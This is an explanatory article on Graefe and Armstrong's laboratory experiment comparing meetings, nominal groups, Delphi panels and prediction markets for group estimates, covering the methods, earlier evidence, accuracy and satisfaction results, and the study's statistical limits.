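# Graefe and Armstrong's experiment on meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets

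## What are the four methods, and why did Armstrong want to replace meetings?

Graefe and Armstrong's laboratory experiment compared four ways of getting one numerical estimate from a group: an ordinary meeting, a nominal group, a Delphi survey and a prediction market. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reported smaller average errors for the three methods with fixed rules than for the meeting, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in January 2011.

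J. Scott Armstrong was a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and edited a handbook on forecasting methods. He had argued in print since at least 2006 that organisations should stop using meetings to make forecasts. Andreas Graefe, an economist from Karlsruhe, Germany, spent two years at Wharton as a visiting scholar. The experiment was part of his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (Graefe, 2009), which he completed with Armstrong as a mentor.

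### How each method works

An unstructured meeting is a face-to-face discussion without set steps, after which the group gives one answer. Suppose five colleagues must estimate what share of a town's households own a dog, and their private estimates are 20, 30, 35, 40 and 75%. In a meeting they can share numbers, reasons and anecdotes, but they can also pick up on who outranks whom and who feels sure. If the head of the department thinks 75%, the group may well settle at 60%. If the colleague who thinks 20% is a trainee who has seen the town's dog-tax register, the others may never hear about it.

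Graefe and Armstrong listed four faults of meetings, drawing on a 1971 article by the management researchers Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq. Just keeping a group going takes time and effort. Groups hurry towards a decision, following one train of thought and leaving parts of the problem unexamined, which psychologists call groupthink. Members who lack confidence or rank keep their doubts to themselves because they feel pressure to conform or fear sanctions. Dominant personalities have too much influence on the result.

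Van de Ven and Delbecq devised the nominal group as a remedy for the problems of meetings. Members first write down their estimates alone, then discuss the problem face to face, with no rules for the discussion. They then separate and write final estimates, which the organiser combines, for instance by taking the median (the middle value when the estimates are ranked by size). Researchers also call the procedure estimate-talk-estimate. Members can explain their estimates as freely as in a meeting, but the private steps reduce the pressure on them. They write their first estimates before a confident speaker can influence them, and they don't have to give their final answers in front of a superior. They also have no need to rush to agree, because the procedure doesn't require agreement. However, the discussion is still an ordinary conversation, and a trainee can still stay silent throughout.

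Delphi, which dates from the 1950s, replaces conversation with writing. An administrator puts a question to the members, who need never meet, and each returns an estimate with any comments. The administrator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and comments, without names, and asks for new estimates. After two or more rounds, the combined estimates from the last round become the group's answer. In the dog example, everyone would see the five estimates and could weigh the remark about the register without knowing that a trainee wrote it. Anonymity helps prevent members from dominating the group or staying silent in front of superiors, and the repeated rounds reduce haste. The choice of average also affects the answer. The mean of the five first guesses is 40% because the single guess of 75% pulls it up, while the median is 35% and would stay the same if the highest guess were 95%.

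In a prediction market, members trade contracts whose payoff depends on the true answer, and the last price before trading ends is the group's estimate. If a contract pays one cent for every percentage point of households that own dogs and trades at 40 cents, the head of the department, who believes the answer is 75%, expects to gain 35 cents on each contract bought. Buying pushes the price up. The trainee, who believes the answer is 20%, expects to gain 20 cents on each contract sold, and selling pushes the price down. For a yes-or-no question, the price represents a probability. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, gave the example of a contract that would pay one dollar if Britain withdrew more than half of its troops from Iraq before the end of that year. A last price of 22 cents meant a 22% chance of withdrawal on that scale.

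Traders are anonymous to one another, so rank and force of personality don't influence them, and they can profit only by acting against the current price, which discourages conformity. But they learn almost nothing from each other except the price. The trainee can sell contracts but can't tell anyone about the register. Many people also find prices hard to interpret. Graefe and Armstrong used an example from September 2008 to show how easily even a financial journalist can misread them. A contract on whether the US government would pass a financial bail-out traded at $80, which meant a probability of 80%, but a writer at CNNMoney.com took it to mean that 80% of the traders expected the bail-out to pass.

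### "Avoid Face-to-Face Meetings"

Armstrong made his case against meetings in an expanded review of *The Wisdom of Crowds*, James Surowiecki's book about why a crowd's average opinion is often more accurate than the opinions of most of its members. Part of the effect is arithmetic. If 33% of the town's households own a dog, the five colleagues are off by 13, 3, 2, 7 and 42 percentage points, or 13.4 on average, while the mean of their guesses is off by only 7. The error of the mean can never exceed the average error of the members, because guesses on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. Anyone can get this gain without any interaction by collecting private answers and averaging them. A meeting is worth holding only if it does better than this simple average of prior estimates.

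In *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions: Avoid Face-to-face Meetings*, Armstrong (2006) asked whether face-to-face meetings are an effective way to get forecasts from teams, and concluded that they do harm. Decision Science News reported in *Do meetings make for worse decisions?* that he had also polled the mailing lists of decision researchers for studies in which face-to-face meetings led to more accurate forecasts or better decisions than alternatives such as virtual teams or prediction markets. He found none. This suggests that the specialists knew of no counterexample, but it is weaker evidence that meetings are worse, since he could also have found none if few people had ever run the comparison.

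Armstrong recommended replacing meetings with markets, nominal groups and virtual teams, according to the summary in MBA Depot's *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions*. He also gave guidelines for problem-solving meetings, so he was not arguing only for abolishing meetings.

In their later paper, Graefe and Armstrong gave largely social reasons why people still use meetings to forecast, despite their poor results. People enjoy human contact and the sense of working together, members who are satisfied with a process are more likely to accept its result, and a group that agrees can share responsibility for a decision. Graefe and Armstrong took acceptance seriously because an accurate forecast is of little use if nobody adopts it, but they saw no evidence that satisfied groups perform better. Meetings were also not the most satisfying method in a 1974 comparison by Van de Ven and Delbecq,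 who gave groups a task of generating ideas. Members of nominal groups were the most satisfied, with little difference between Delphi and meetings.

The journal Foresight (2006) printed three commentaries with the article. Marcus O'Connor called his "Forecasting Meetings Are Really Not About Forecasting". The title suggests an objection that no study of accuracy can settle. If a company's monthly forecasting meeting exists to commit the sales and production departments to one plan, a more accurate forecast from a survey does not replace it. Joe Smith's title, "A Depersonalized Interactive Process is the Key", is closer to Armstrong's own position and could also describe Delphi. Jamilya Kasymova and Catalin Vieru wrote on "Business Objectives, Forecasters and Meetings". Elsewhere in the issue, Rogelio Oliva and Noel Watson described how a company called Leitax used consensus forecasting to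 keep its departments' different incentives and blind spots from spoiling its forecasts. In the dog example, by contrast, none of the five colleagues gains from a high or a low answer.

Reid Hastie, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who had written a book on group decisions with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gave a fuller reply years later. In a remark quoted on Jason Kottke's blog under the title *Regarding meetings*, he said that meetings generally make individuals perform below their capacity and that every organisation has too many of them, but that this was no reason to always avoid them. In an essay for The Conversation, *Beware the perils of groupthink, yet meetings can still be useful*, he wrote that Armstrong had taken the case against meetings "to the extreme".

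One part of Hastie's argument concerns bias. Groups make some individual errors worse, such as underestimating how long a task will take or putting more money into a failing project because so much has already been spent on it. They correct others, such as overestimating unlikely events and clinging to the first piece of evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring directly distorts numerical estimates, so this point applies to the kind of judgment Armstrong was concerned with. But it does not favor unstructured meetings over the alternatives, because nominal groups also include discussion and Delphi also shows each member other people's numbers.

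The other part concerns scope. Hastie wrote that a prediction market or a plain average may forecast the Oscar winners very well, but that nobody makes a film worthy of an Oscar without extensive face-to-face teamwork, and that most collective work in organisations is more like making the film. He was enthusiastic about markets and Delphi for forecasting. He also advised managers to separate the stage at which a group generates solutions from the stage at which it chooses one, and to seek out information that members have not shared, which goes some way towards a structured method. Hastie and Armstrong therefore had similar views on how to get a single number out of a group, but disagreed about how much of an organisation's work consists of doing so.

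### Delphi or a market?

In a 2007 paper, Armstrong, Graefe and the forecasting researcher Kesten Green proposed replacing most face-to-face meetings with Delphi, except those that involve negotiation or selling. They had used Delphi to forecast prison populations, choose among applicants for academic posts and decide how many meals to order for conference lunches. They answered the complaint that Delphi is expensive with a taxi meter for meetings. Everyone present enters a billing rate into a computer, which displays the running cost as they talk.

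Green and colleagues issued two versions of the paper. The first, dated 31 August 2007, listed eight advantages of Delphi over prediction markets but had no list of the advantages of markets over Delphi. A longer version, issued three weeks later, included three points in favour of markets and changed the abstract's description of Delphi from "greatly under-utilized" to "under-utilized".

Several of Delphi's eight advantages over prediction markets arise because a market has to pay traders. Payment requires an outcome that everyone will eventually know, such as a vote share or a sales figure, whereas a Delphi panel can consider questions that will never be settled. Some problems are hard or impossible to write as a contract, and many people do not know how to turn their beliefs into a price. Confidentiality is harder to keep in a market, and profiting from certain outcomes is offensive. For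 example, the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a planned market on events such as regime changes and terrorist attacks one day after its announcement. Traders may also try to manipulate the price, whereas a Delphi administrator chooses the panel and can limit the effect of extreme answers by using the median.

Other advantages come from the comments, which let panel members bring in new ideas and learn from one another. Members can also see which information the group has already taken into account, so they do not each search for the same facts. This also makes them less likely to produce a cascade like those in markets, where some traders treat a price movement as news and their reactions set off others. Finally, Delphi needs only 5 to 20 experts who have agreed to take part, while traders in a market that small have little incentive to trade and so reveal what they know.

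Green and colleagues also gave three points in favour of markets. First, they conceded that Delphi panels may converge because members feel pressure to conform, and that the apparent consensus can hide disagreement. Anonymity makes this less of a problem than in meetings but does not eliminate it, whereas traders have a reason to challenge the group. Second, markets can run continuously and take in news as it arrives, while a Delphi study usually gives one result at one time. Third, traders select themselves, entering when they think they know something that the price does not yet reflect, so the organiser does not have to find suitable experts. They concluded that markets should do better on short-term, simple questions when many people can take part and the organiser wants only the group's answer.

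They also saw limits to Delphi. If panel members are misinformed, further rounds only make them more confident in their mistaken beliefs. In one Delphi study of economic growth, most participants believed that support for higher education helps growth, and a small minority believed that it hurts. Green and his colleagues thought the organisers should have looked up the research instead of asking. Delphi also cannot help when individual experts have nothing valid to contribute. Green and Armstrong had found this to be true of unaided forecasts of how negotiations and other conflicts end.

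Green and colleagues reasoned that feedback between rounds is useful only when participants can offer each other new information, and this limit matters more than the others for the experiment. If the participants all know the same things, one round of an expert survey is enough. (They called such a one-round survey a "nominal group", a different use of the term from the three-step procedure described above.) A structured method can protect members from each other's influence, which only requires asking them privately and averaging their answers. It can also pass knowledge from those who have it to those who lack it, which requires communication. When five people all half-remember the same newspaper article about dogs, only the protection helps, and every method that provides it should do about equally well. If one of them has seen the register, communication becomes valuable, and some methods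 may do better than others.

### The evidence before the experiment

The evidence favoured Delphi, but there was little of it. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi with unstructured groups, and found Delphi more accurate in five, less accurate in one and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical judgment tasks, which left three wins for Delphi, one loss and two ties. An earlier review by Fred Woudenberg, in 1991, had also found Delphi slightly ahead. The three-to-one count ignores the size of each study and the margin between the methods. It could also be due to luck. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least three of the four untied studies about 31% of the time by chance.

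Studies of nominal groups conflicted. In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues found that nominal groups gave more accurate numerical estimates than unstructured meetings or Delphi. Gregory Fischer compared the same methods in 1981 and found no differences. In 1982, David Boje and Keith Murnighan compared nominal groups with Delphi and people working alone. They found no difference in accuracy between nominal groups and Delphi, although participants rated nominal groups as more satisfying and more effective. The case for structured methods over meetings therefore rested mostly on Delphi, but the one study that found a difference in accuracy between Delphi and nominal groups favoured nominal groups, which include a face-to-face discussion partway through.

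Prediction markets had done well against other forecasting methods. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade on election results, with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, and the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. That advantage disappeared when Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien averaged the polls and damped their swings. Inside the computer firm Hewlett-Packard, a market on future sales beat the official forecast in six cases out of eight. But in 2010 Graefe and Armstrong still knew of no study that had compared a prediction market with a meeting, a nominal group or a Delphi panel, so Armstrong's appeal to the mailing lists could hardly have turned up a meeting that beat a market. When he, Green and Graefe wrote in 2007 that markets forecast more accurately than unstructured meetings, they had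 no direct comparison to support the claim.

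## What did the 2011 experiment do, and what did it find?

Graefe and Armstrong put the same ten questions to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods. The Wharton Behavioral Lab recruited 227 University of Pennsylvania students, and each student was randomly assigned to a method. Group size depended on how many students turned up for a session. All but two groups had four to six members; one nominal group had three and one market had seven. Meetings averaged 4.7 people, nominal groups 4.9, Delphi panels 5.4 and markets 5.6.

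Every session lasted an hour. Meetings and nominal groups used a small meeting room, while Delphi panels and traders sat at computers behind partition walls that kept them from talking. The students could make notes but could not look anything up, and they did not learn the answers until the whole study was over.

The questions came from the *World Almanac and Book of Facts 2008*. Participants had to estimate a percentage for each question, which included a related figure. For example, one question gave the share of Americans aged 25 and over who had completed four years of college in 1980, which was 17%, and participants estimated the share in 2006. The correct answer was 28%. Percentages suited the market software because they could serve directly as prices between 0 and 100. A market also needs an opening price, which gives traders a hint about the answer, so Graefe and Armstrong put the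 hint in the question so that every group would see it.

Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose facts that no student was likely to know much more about than the others. This corresponds to the case in the dog example where nobody has seen the tax register. Graefe thought such questions resembled many that firms face, like what a current market share of 4.2% will be in two years.

Each student received $10 for coming and could win more for accuracy. Meetings, nominal groups and Delphi panels competed as teams against other groups using the same method. Each of the top two teams split $50, each of the next two split $25, and each of the two after that split $15. Traders competed against the other members of their own market, where the best earned $6, the second $5 and the third $4. A student in a meeting therefore gained by helping the others, while a trader did not.

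### What did the researchers expect?

Graefe and Armstrong expected all three structured methods to be more accurate than meetings, but did not predict how the three would rank. They sent the design to researchers, mainly people with experience of prediction markets, and eight replied with predictions. The eight included Robin Hanson, who devised a widely used pricing rule for such markets; Gene Rowe, who had co-written the 1999 review of Delphi; and Kesten Green, Armstrong's frequent co-author. Their combined ranking put Delphi first, followed by markets, nominal groups and meetings. None expected meetings to do better than any of the structured methods.

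When Graefe presented the study at a forecasting symposium in Nice and a workshop on prediction markets in Chicago, he also asked the audiences how well they expected each method to do. Both audiences expected markets to do best and meetings worst.

### One question through all four methods

In 1900, 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over. What was the percentage in 2000? The answer is 12.4%.

Members of a meeting sat around a table, talked until they had a number, and wrote it on a single sheet as the group's answer. The 11 meetings' answers were off by 7.8 percentage points on average. Most of them were probably too high, at around 20%, because an equally large error in the other direction would put the answer below 5%, barely above the figure for 1900.

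The students in a nominal group spread out over three tables and had ten minutes to answer all ten questions alone. They then had 20 minutes for discussion before they wrote their final estimates. The group's answer was the median of those estimates. If five members ended with 11, 14, 16, 20 and 30%, for example, the group's answer would be 16%, which is 3.6 points above the correct answer of 12.4%. The actual nominal groups missed by 5.1 points on average.

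Delphi panels answered in two rounds, using free software from the Forecasting Principles website. With each estimate, members entered a lower and an upper bound to show how uncertain they were. They could also add a comment, such as that people live much longer than they did in 1900. Before the second round, everyone saw all the estimates and comments, along with the mean, the median and a measure of the spread. The group's answer was the median of the second-round estimates, and it was off by 3.5 points on average.

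The markets ran on software that Inkling Markets, a Chicago company, had designed for beginners. Each trader received $30,000 in play money to trade ten contracts, one for each question. The contract on older Americans opened at $4.10 and paid out $12.40. Traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that can buy or sell at any time, so they did not need to find a partner.

Christiansen (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, described the software's interface in his own trials, where traders predicted the winners of rowing races. Traders chose whether the chances of an event were higher than, lower than, or exactly equal to the current price. Those who chose "exactly" were told to wait until the price changed. The others saw what a trade would cost and the approximate price after it.

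A student who believed that 10% of Americans were 65 or over would buy at the opening price of $4.10, expecting to gain $5.90 on the first contract. Each purchase raised the price, and the student would stop buying at $10, where the expected gain reached zero. If other traders then pushed the price to $15, the student would sell, expecting to gain $5 per contract. The payout was $12.40, so a contract bought at $4.10 earned $8.30 and one sold at $15 earned $2.60. But a contract sold at $11 lost $1.40, although the student would have expected to gain $1. The markets' closing prices were off by 6.5 points on average.

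### How accurate were the methods?

Over all ten questions, Delphi had the smallest mean absolute error, at 5.62 percentage points, followed by nominal groups (5.92), markets (7.07) and meetings (7.21). Meetings came last, as everyone had predicted, but the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant overall. With 44 groups, equally accurate methods could plausibly produce gaps this large by chance. The order was the same when Graefe measured errors as a percentage of the true answer, with median errors of 21% for Delphi, 25% for nominal groups, 27% for markets and 30% for meetings.

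The table below gives the mean absolute error on each question in percentage points, calculated from the differences Graefe and Armstrong reported. An asterisk means the method differed significantly from meetings on that question.

| Percentage to estimate | Figure in the question | Answer | Meetings | Nominal groups | Delphi | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 65 and over, 2000 | 4.1 (1900) | 12.4 | 7.76 | 5.07 | 3.47* | 6.54 |
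| China's share of internet users, 2006 | 17.3 (US share) | 10.8 | 4.53 | 5.06 | 5.86 | 7.89 |
| Share of GDP spent on health, 2003 | 6.9 (1970) | 15.2 | 3.86 | 1.67 | 2.48 | 3.70 |
| Americans over 25 with four years of college, 2006 | 17.0 (1980) | 28.0 | 6.36 | 6.09 | 6.62 | 4.49 |
| World population living in Australia and Oceania, 2000 | 13.3 (Africa) | 0.3 | 2.41 | 2.50 | 3.61 | 4.76* |
| Overweight US children aged 6 to 11, 2004 | 4.0 (1974) | 18.8 | 13.98 | 6.05* | 4.24* | 8.46 |
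| US children living with two parents, 2005 | 85.2 (1970) | 67.3 | 7.19 | 6.39 | 4.42 | 6.21 |
| US households with a computer, 2002 | 24.1 (1994) | 60.0 | 15.00 | 14.18 | 7.79 | 8.50 |
| US share of motor vehicle production, 2006 | 75.7 (1950) | 23.1 | 10.12 | 10.34 | 15.61 | 18.04* |
| Americans under five, 2000 | 11.3 (1960) | 6.8 | 0.86 | 1.86* | 2.07 | 2.12* |
| All ten questions | | | 7.21 | 5.92 | 5.62 | 7.07 |

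Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on the questions about older Americans and overweight children, and not significantly less accurate on any. Nominal groups did better than meetings on overweight children and worse on the share of Americans under five. Markets did not significantly outperform meetings on any question, and did worse on three: the population of Australia and Oceania, motor vehicle production, and the share of Americans under five.

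The methods look more evenly matched when differences that were not significant are included. Meetings and Delphi each had the smallest error of the four methods on four of the ten questions. Delphi's overall lead comes mainly from wide margins on the questions about overweight children and household computers. On all four questions where meetings did best, the answer was lower than the figure in the question. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and with only ten questions it may be a coincidence. Markets had smaller errors than meetings on six questions, but their larger errors on the other four, especially the one about motor vehicles, offset most of that advantage.

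### Did interaction improve on a simple average?

Members of the nominal groups, the Delphi panels and six of the 11 markets wrote down private estimates before they interacted, while trading began at once in the other five markets. The private estimates were about equally accurate under all three methods, so no method started with noticeably better-informed students.

Delphi, nominal groups and prediction markets all produced group answers closer to the truth than the average member's prior estimate, by 3.60, 3.10 and 3.05 points respectively. All three gains were statistically significant. Averaging the prior estimates, without any interaction, would have achieved most of this improvement. Delphi beat that simple average by only 0.54 points, nominal groups by 0.41 and markets by 0.17, and only Delphi's gain was significant. For Delphi, averaging the first-round answers would have produced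 about 3.1 of the 3.6 points.

The overall gains were small, but accuracy on some questions rose or fell by more. After discussion, the nominal groups' answer on motor vehicle production was 8.8 points closer to the truth than the simple average, but their answer on household computers was 5 points further away. On the question about older Americans, the nominal groups' error rose from 4.2 points for the simple average to 5.1 for the final answer, while the Delphi panels' error fell from 4.4 to 3.5. Neither of these two changes was significant. Markets did worse than the simple average on six questions, but with only six markets to compare, none of these differences was significant.

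Members of meetings wrote nothing down in advance, so a meeting can't be compared with the simple average of its own members' estimates. Because students were assigned to groups at random, meetings can be roughly compared with the averages of the other students' estimates instead. Over all ten questions, the simple average missed by about 6.3 points in the nominal groups and 6.2 in the Delphi panels, while the meetings missed by 7.2. If the students in the meetings knew as much as the others, averaging their estimates without meeting might have been slightly more accurate, but Graefe and Armstrong did not test this difference.

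### What did the participants think?

After the group work, the students rated their group and the procedure on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Graefe and Armstrong expected nominal groups to get the most favourable ratings, followed by meetings, Delphi and markets. The mean ratings in Graefe's dissertation largely follow that order.

| Rating | Meetings | Nominal groups | Delphi | Markets |
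|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Difficulty of taking part | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in the group's answers | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Freedom to contribute | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Cooperation | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Disagreement | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Time well spent | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Effectiveness | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

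Traders found their method by far the hardest, even though they had watched a video tutorial and used software for beginners. They were also less satisfied and felt less free to contribute than members of Delphi panels, and these differences were statistically significant. Graefe and Armstrong suggested that trading was unfamiliar and that traders may have felt cut off because they never learned why others bought or sold.

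Members of meetings enjoyed the procedure and found their groups cooperative, but they had the least confidence in the answers. This surprised Graefe and Armstrong, who had expected people who cooperate and agree to trust the result too. They guessed that members noticed that the discussion had not brought out everything the group knew. The ratings for freedom to contribute fit this explanation, since members of meetings felt less free to contribute than members of Delphi panels, who could not speak to each other.

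Confidence differed little between the methods, with only 0.6 points between Delphi and meetings. Still, the four methods ranked in the same order for confidence as for accuracy, although the students rated their confidence before learning the answers. Delphi panels reported both the most confidence and the most disagreement. Graefe and Armstrong saw some value in the disagreement because it can alert people using the estimate to its uncertainty.

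### What did people do with the group's answer?

Managers often consult a group and then decide alone. To study this, Graefe asked members of meetings, Delphi panels and markets to give one more private estimate for each question after they had seen the group's answer. The two most accurate members of each group won bonuses of $3 and $2, which they had not known about during the group work. He excluded the nominal groups because he had to calculate their medians by hand after the session. He also excluded two Delphi panels that had given no final estimates. That left 160 people and 1,596 estimates.

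People departed from the group's answer in 81% of these estimates. They did so 74% of the time after a meeting, 73% after Delphi and 93% after a market. Only 41 of the traders' 606 estimates matched the market price, and ten of those came from one person. Graefe took this as a sign that people had little trust in markets. But he counted any difference as a departure, however small, and some of the departures from markets may be rounding, since a price can close on a decimal while people in a meeting tend to agree on round numbers. The largest departures came after meetings. The bonus may also have encouraged people to depart from the group's answer under all three methods, because someone who copied it could not beat others who did the same.

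Traders who overrode the market usually became less accurate. Over the ten questions, 38 of the 61 traders did worse than their market and 22 did better. The traders' median error was 29% of the true answer, compared with 24% for the market prices. After meetings, 26 people did better than their group and 24 did worse, and after Delphi, 25 did better and 18 did worse. But on individual questions, the three methods hardly differed. Under each, 54 to 56% of departures from the group's estimate made it less accurate. Traders may have done worse overall partly because they overrode the group much more often.

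Traders were also poor judges of when to depart from the price. They were more confident in their own final estimates than in the market's, but those who gained the most confidence were not more accurate. Members of meetings moved further from the group's answer when it was less accurate, although the correlation was weak (0.17). Delphi panels and markets showed no such relationship. Graefe's explanation was that people who have heard a discussion know the reasons behind the answer, whereas traders cannot tell from a price why others traded.

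Finally, Graefe took the median of each group's revised estimates. For meetings, this comes close to a nominal group without its first step, because members talk and then answer in private. The median was more accurate than the answer the group had agreed on in eight of the 11 meetings and less accurate in two. The typical error fell from 32% to 29%, but with so few groups this improvement was not statistically significant. For Delphi, the revised estimates amounted to a third round. They improved the answers of seven of the nine panels, and the error fell from 19% to 18%, a very small but statistically significant improvement. For prediction markets, the median was more accurate than the market price in four of the 11 markets and less accurate in six.

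## How much can the experiment show?

With only 11 groups per method, Graefe and Armstrong could reliably detect only large differences in accuracy. Groups using the same method vary in accuracy because some contain better guessers, and the standard deviation measures this spread. If Delphi panels really were better than meetings by half a standard deviation, a test at the usual 5% level comparing 11 panels with 11 meetings would detect the advantage only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would have needed about 64 groups per method, or some 1,300 students instead of 227.

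The lack of a significant overall difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. Graefe and Armstrong wrote that Delphi "was as accurate as" meetings on eight of the ten questions, but they meant only that their tests found no significant difference. Those eight include the question about household computers, where Delphi panels missed by 7.8 percentage points and meetings by 15.0, and the one about motor vehicle production, where Delphi panels missed by 15.6 points and meetings by 10.1. To show that two methods are equally accurate, a researcher has to choose the largest gap that would count as no difference and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Confidence intervals for the differences in accuracy would help, but Graefe and Armstrong gave intervals only for the participants' ratings.

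Armstrong (2007) argued in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* that researchers should not report significance tests at all. He recommended effect sizes, confidence intervals, replications and meta-analyses instead. He worried that people would discard a small study because its result was not significant, even though it could later add to a pooled estimate. He also wrote that he and his co-authors usually included some tests to win over journal reviewers. By his standard, the main result is that, compared with meetings, the average error was 22% smaller for Delphi, 18% smaller for nominal groups and 2% smaller for markets. But without the confidence intervals and replications he also recommended, nobody can tell whether a 22% reduction would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

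The tests on single questions have a different problem. Graefe and Armstrong ran 30 of them, comparing each of three structured methods with meetings on ten questions. If the methods were equally accurate, one or two of the 30 would still be significant by chance. They found seven, so some of the differences are probably real, but three favoured a structured method and four favoured meetings. The tests also overlap, because they compare all three structured methods with the same 11 meetings. If the groups in those meetings happened to guess badly about overweight children, every other method would look accurate by comparison on that question.

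The meetings may also have started with weaker guessers. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but nobody can check, because members of meetings gave no estimates before they talked. There was a good reason not to ask for any, since writing down private estimates first would have made the meetings more like nominal groups. Graefe and Armstrong solved the same problem with the markets by collecting private estimates in only six of the 11, and they could have collected them in only some of the meetings too.

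Delphi's gain of 0.54 points over the simple average of prior estimates is also hard to interpret, because it compares the median of the second-round estimates with the mean of the first-round estimates. In the dog example, where the true share was 33%, switching from the mean to the median of the same estimates cuts the error from 7 points to 2. Some of Delphi's gain may have come from this switch, and comparing the medians of both rounds would show how much. The test was also one-tailed, so it counted only differences in one direction as evidence. A two-tailed test would double the probability of getting such a gain by chance, which could put it above the 5% threshold.

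### How much does the ranking depend on single questions?

The table below shows how much lower each method's average error was than that of meetings, in percentage points, and how this difference changes with the choice of questions. A negative number means that meetings were more accurate.

| Questions included | Nominal groups | Delphi | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.29 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
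| Without overweight children | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.46 |
| Without household computers | 1.34 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Without both of these | 0.51 | −0.13 | −1.33 |
| Without motor vehicle production | 1.45 | 2.38 | 1.03 |
| Only the five with an answer above the stated figure | 2.78 | 4.47 | 3.05 |
| Only the five with an answer below the stated figure | −0.21 | −1.29 | −2.78 |

Without the question about overweight children, Delphi's lead over meetings shrinks by more than half and markets become less accurate than meetings. Without the question about household computers, nominal groups become more accurate than Delphi. With both questions removed, Delphi is slightly less accurate than meetings. But Delphi's lead over meetings grows to about 2.4 points without its worst question, motor vehicle production. Only nominal groups stay more accurate than meetings in all of these cases, by 0.5 to 1.5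 points.

The last two rows extend the pattern in the questions where meetings did best. The correct answer was below the figure in the question for five questions and above it for five. On four of the five questions with a lower answer, all three structured methods did worse than meetings; the exception was the question about the share of children living with two parents. On the five questions with a higher answer, all three did better than meetings, except that Delphi was 0.26 points worse on the question about college graduates.

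This pattern has no known cause and may be a coincidence. People's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen doesn't explain it, because that would lead to errors on both kinds of question. Still, the ranking could depend heavily on the choice of questions. Meetings might have ranked first if the true share had been lower than the stated figure on most of them.

### Were meetings better on hard questions?

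The four methods kept the same order when Graefe measured errors as a percentage of the correct answer, but this measure gives more weight to questions with small correct answers. Australia and Oceania had 0.3% of the world's population. The typical meeting answered 2%, the typical nominal group 2.5%, the typical Delphi panel 4% and the typical market 5.5%. The meeting's answer was 1.7 points too high, an error of 567%. On household computers, the typical meeting was off by about 10 points, but that is an error of 17%, so the smaller miss on population counted 33 times as much.

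Percentage errors also treat high and low guesses differently, because a guess that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Graefe limited the effect of extreme values by reporting medians. He also repeated the analysis with the error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the answer by the smaller, and got similar results. According to the instructions for nominal groups, this ratio would decide who won the prizes, so those students had a reason to aim for estimates that were close in proportion, not just in points.

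Graefe then sorted the questions by how confident 87 students had been in their private estimates. Meetings were significantly more accurate than Delphi and markets on the three questions with the lowest confidence, which were about Americans under five, China's share of internet users and motor vehicle production. All three structured methods were significantly more accurate than meetings on the three questions with the highest confidence, which were about older Americans, household computers and overweight children.

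Graefe took low confidence as a sign that a question was hard. He suggested that only a few members know anything useful about a hard question, and that they can persuade the others more easily by talking. On an easy question, most members know something, and structured methods are better at combining what they know because group pressure affects these methods less.

The confidence ratings only weakly support this idea. They ranged only from 2.79 to 3.46 on a seven-point scale, so the students were unsure about all the questions. The line between "hard" and "moderate" questions fell between ratings of 2.82 and 2.85. Errors in the meetings were also largest on the supposedly easy questions, averaging 12.2 points, compared with 5.2 points on the supposedly hard ones.

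The private estimates fit Graefe's labels better. The simple average of the Delphi members' first estimates missed by about 9.8 points on the hard questions and 4.4 on the easy ones. His explanation also requires discussion to help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones, and the nominal groups' results include one example of each. On motor vehicle production, their error fell from about 19 points before the discussion to 10 after it, about the same as in the meetings. On household computers, it rose from 9 points to 14, again close to the meetings' error. Delphi panels, which could exchange only written comments, changed less on both questions.

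But these two questions were picked out after the fact. All three "hard" questions also had an answer below the stated figure, and all three "easy" ones had an answer above it, so any difference between the two sets could come from either difficulty or direction. The explanation also fits poorly with how Graefe and Armstrong chose the questions, because they looked for facts that no student was likely to know much more about than the other students. Their journal article does not include this analysis.

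### Why were the differences so small?

Graefe and Armstrong offered several reasons why the advantage of structured methods was not clearer, and called them speculation.

The students all knew roughly the same things, which fits the small gains over the simple average. Graefe and Armstrong contrasted the almanac questions with choosing a site for a shop, where one expert may know about wages and property costs, another about traffic and a third about the customers who live nearby. They expected structured methods to have a much larger advantage there. That is possible, but the experiment included no such problem. Free conversation may also become more useful when people know different things.

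Almanac questions may also be a poor guide to forecasting. Graefe and Armstrong cited a 1986 article in which George Wright and Peter Ayton reported some evidence that findings about how well people judge their own certainty on general knowledge questions do not carry over to forecasts.

Another reason is that the meetings had no hierarchy. Students have less reason than a company's employees to keep quiet in front of one another. Graefe and Armstrong therefore thought the experiment had favoured meetings. This is plausible, but they did not compare groups with and without ranks. They also used group pressure to explain why members of meetings had the least confidence in their answers. Some pressure can arise among equals, but then it is unclear how much the lack of hierarchy removed.

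Graefe and Armstrong pointed out that traders in the prediction markets could not explain why they bought or sold. They suggested adding a forum or chat room, which several commercial markets already had, but knew of no research on whether this improves accuracy. In his dissertation, Graefe warned that it could also create a new opportunity for manipulation.

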